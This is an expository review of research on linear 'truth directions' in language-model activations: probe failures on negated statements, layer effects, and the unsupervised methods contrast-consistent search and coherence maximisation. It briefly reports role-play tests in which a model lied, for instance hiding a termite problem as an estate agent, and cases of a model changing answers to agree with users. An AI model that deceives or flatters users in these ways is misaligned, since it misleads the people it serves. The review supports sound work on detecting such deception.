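In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The statements covered six topics, including cities and animals. Researchers often score such classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so chance is 0.5. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* and got an AUROC of at least 0.96.

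Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that it failed on negated ones. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

Probes for truth might be detecting how probable a sentence is. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested this with Llama 2 models. For statements that place a city in a country, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the statement. For negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. For negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlation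 was −0.89.

Marks and Tegmark then trained a probe to detect probable text, using passages without factual claims that ended in either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable. This probe worked on affirmative statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability nearly coincide (0.95). It did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

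Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better. In the two larger models, a probe trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites classified more than 95% of the Spanish-word statements correctly. That result alone doesn't rule out that the probe detects sentence probability, which would also have worked on those statements. Better evidence comes from adding negated city statements to the training set, which improved results mainly on the negated Spanish-word statements, where a probe for probable text should fail.

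They also tested whether a direction affects what the model says, by steering it with the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They measured how far its answers about new false statements moved:

effect = (D after the change − D before it) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Here D is the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE". An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In Llama 2 13B, the direction found from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on statements about Spanish words. A direction found by logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, classified statements about as accurately but had an effect of only 0.33.

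However, the direction for probable text had an effect of 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true statements about Spanish words are also probable. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses something related to truth when it labels statements, but doesn't clearly show whether it uses truth or probability. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

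### A second direction for negated statements

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure on negated statements with two directions. They approximate the activations *a* for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ g + τ p s

where μ is the average for statements of the same topic and form. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction g points from false to true in both forms. The polarity-sensitive direction s points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

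Going from false to true therefore changes the activations by 2(g + s) in affirmative statements and by 2(g − s) in negated ones. If a probe learns only from the averages of affirmative statements, it finds the direction g + s. Along that direction, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

(g + s) · (g − s) = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖²

If g and s are equally long, the gap disappears. If s is longer, the probe ranks negated statements backwards.

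Training on both forms makes it possible to separate g from s. In Llama 3 8B, g alone distinguished true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 across both forms. A classifier built on g was 93.9% accurate on topics left out of its training, about the same as logistic regression (94.6%). On 104 replies from role-plays in which the model sometimes lied, for instance as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, the classifier scored 93.8%, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

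The activations also contained information correlated with truth outside these two directions. After the researchers removed both directions, a new probe could still classify statements about cities as true or false, but it failed on other topics. A probe trained on one topic can therefore succeed by using a feature that is not generally correlated with truth.

### Was the probe or the model at fault?

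In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute probes' failures on negated statements to weaker models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on every topic in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. However, the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so some of the successful probes may have been only slightly better than chance.

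Haller and colleagues instead trained and tested their probe on negated statements, and it worked about as well as on affirmative ones. The activations therefore contained information about whether negated statements were true, and the problem was applying a probe trained on one form to the other.

What a truth probe detects also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. They worked on both affirmative and negated statements only in the middle layers.

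At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

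These accounts are compatible, since a more capable model may form a general direction more clearly, and a probe still has to read the right layer. The reversal in early layers also suggests that a badly placed probe detects something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark propose that it detects close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". Paris and France are closely associated even in a sentence that contains "not", and a model could learn this association from the words appearing together.

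### New domains and the "kind of writer" reading

If a direction tracked whether the current writer is reliable, earlier errors in the same text should affect its scores. Bao and colleagues tested something close to this by training probes on simple statements and applying them to multiple-choice questions that followed five worked examples. The probes judged the final answer almost equally well when three of the five examples were wrong. This is evidence against the probes simply tracking the reliability of the whole text, at least at the layer tested. The probes also helped modestly in choosing answers to trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B's sampled answers were correct 55.3% of the time, and those that a probe classified as true were correct 64.1% of the time.

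In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using more varied statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the others.

This transfer is hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction tracks truth about the world. One "true" fictional statement is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which never happened but agrees with nearly everything written about Frodo. One ethical statement is "I told the jury the correct information", which describes good behaviour rather than a known fact. The probes may have detected a broad property, such as whether a knowledgeable or approving writer would accept the statement.

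Another test asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user expected false statements in this setting, the researchers labelled true statements as lies and false statements as honest. A probe that tracked literal truth should have had an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked what the assumed speaker was supposed to say should have had an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on the other material scored about 0.55, which matches neither prediction. They also did little better than chance at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with a user.

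A probe trained on all the domains together worked well on every one, so Ying and colleagues argue that both general and narrow truth directions exist. But the model may not use the general one. When they altered the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its preference for correct answers grew along most of the narrow directions but shrank along the general one. The effects were small, averaging 0.05 and −0.07 in log probability.

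### Changes of wording and instructions

A direction that tracked only the truth of a claim should still work when the claim contains a typo. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to statements, reordered them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered version, so a poor result could not come from applying a probe to a kind of text it wasn't trained on. In all four model families, the probes did worse as the statements became less like ordinary training text. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

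This suggests that the representation depends on familiar wording, but it doesn't prove that the stored knowledge is fragile. A typo can also stop a model from recognising the subject of a sentence, so it never retrieves the fact.

The researchers also compared subjects such as history and marketing, using the probability of the questions' text as a rough measure of how well the training data covered each one. Representations of better-covered subjects were not consistently more robust. Because the measure reflects how familiar the text is rather than how much evidence supports a fact, we can't conclude from this result whether corroboration makes a representation more robust.

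Instructions also change the directions that probes find. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two versions gave nearly perpendicular directions. A direction found while a model reads a statement may therefore differ from the one the model uses when asked to judge that statement.

### Using negation to find truth without labels

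Supervised probes need someone to say which statements are true. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give each one a probability of being true, p⁺ for the statement and p⁻ for the negation. The loss for a pair is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

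The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would also make the first term zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 have a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 have a loss of 0.

The loss is also zero for 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", and researchers have to settle that separately.

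In Bürger and colleagues' tests, the method was 84.8% accurate on new topics and 73% accurate on the role-play replies. Its results varied more between training runs than those of supervised probes.

The main objection, made by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in 2023, is that many features besides truth satisfy the same condition. If one member of every pair has any given yes-or-no property and the other lacks it, a probe that gives 1 to the member with the property and 0 to the other has a loss of zero.

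One such property is "contains no negation." Burns and colleagues removed its most obvious form by subtracting the average activation for each half of the pairs. But "a conspiracy theorist would say this" could satisfy the condition just as well as truth, as long as the theorist accepts exactly one statement in each pair. Consistency between a statement and its negation therefore can't distinguish a true system of beliefs from a coherent false one.

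On the simple statements that Marks and Tegmark used, the method was still about as accurate as supervised probes in the larger models. But the loss alone gives no reason to expect the method to find truth, so its success depends on truth being among the most prominent features of the model's activations for the pairs it is given.

### Finding labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to meet this objection with a stronger condition. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. For a dataset D of claims x with labels y, the score is

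score(D) = α × [sum over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)] − (number of contradictions)

The model computes the probability of each label with the other labelled claims in its prompt. The constant α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to logical consistency. Without the logical consistency term, labelling every claim "true" could score well, because the labels would be easy to predict. That term penalizes simple contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same question correct.

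There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. Fix any contradictions that the new label creates.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. Otherwise, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

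The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of contrast-consistent search at its best layer and that of the same models fine-tuned on external labels.

| Task | Labels from the search | Contrast-consistent search | External labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
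| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better assistant reply | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

On TruthfulQA, starting the search with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately. Removing the logical check also did little harm there, but it usually ruined the results on assistant replies, because the search then gave every comparison the same label.

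TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions, so the method should have done poorly on them if the model's most predictable labelling had followed popular belief. But nobody counted how often the training text repeats each misconception, so correct answers could still be the majority view. The labels might also follow what a careful writer would say, or a simpler pattern. Joshi and colleagues noted, for example, that "no" tends to be the right answer. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the benchmark was in Llama's training data, although the model was right only about 60% of the time when asked without examples.

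The researchers also made a set of labels that was as accurate as the search's labels but had randomly placed errors. Models did substantially worse with these labels in their prompts. The researchers suspect that the search's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. The method may therefore recover the model's concept of a correct answer, including its systematic mistakes.

The search also fails when the intended concept isn't prominent in the model. The researchers built a task that defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The search did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favoured that rule.

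*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects this kind of search to compression. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description under the pretrained model. As with the compression argument for pretraining, this does not guarantee truth, because mutual predictability would favour a coherent false system if the pretrained model assigned it a higher likelihood than the true one.

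### What a probe can show about mutual consistency

In the search, labels can predict one another, and so score highly, even when the labeled claims are unrelated. A correct label on a claim about Boston's rainfall can help the model label a claim about vaccines because it indicates that the labels stand for truth, even though Boston's rainfall is no evidence about vaccines.

Ordinary truth probes have the same limitation. A probe could classify both Velling's birth year and her age as true even if the model stored them as two unconnected facts.

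Probes trained on single statements often work on statements joined with "and", such as "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany". This doesn't show that the model represents consistency among facts, because neither half makes the other more probable, and the model needs only to judge each half and combine the results.

Probes did worse on statements that combined more facts. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe was nearly perfect when the list had two cities. When it had five, a probe trained on five-city statements had an AUROC of 0.82, and one trained on two-city statements had only 0.57. The longer statements required more intermediate results, but they also contained more words. The probes could read only linear information at the final token, so the model may have combined the facts in a form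 that they missed.

According to Poulis and colleagues, Stefan Schouten and colleagues showed in 2025 that adding a premise before a statement can shift a truth probe's assessment of it. The truth direction can therefore respond to a neighbouring claim as well as to the statement itself, although both claims were in the model's prompt.

A probe for mutual consistency would need labels for the fit between claims rather than for their truth. Invented people are useful here because no statement about them is true or false on its own. Pairing two birth years with two ages on the last day of 2008 gives two combinations that fit and two that don't:

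| | Aged 47 | Aged 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1961 | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Born in 1956 | Doesn't fit | Fits |

Each year and each age appears once in a fitting pair and once in a conflicting one, so neither alone predicts whether a pair fits. If the activations were only the sum of a part for the year and a part for the age, no linear probe could separate the fitting pairs from the conflicting ones. A linear probe that succeeded on new people, dates and kinds of fact would therefore indicate that the model had computed whether the claims agree.

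Even then, the probe would show only that the model can represent consistency between claims in its prompt. To test whether separate training documents affect each other, researchers could add a probe to the controlled experiment with the newspaper story about Velling's age and check whether the story raises the truth score for "Velling was born in 1961".
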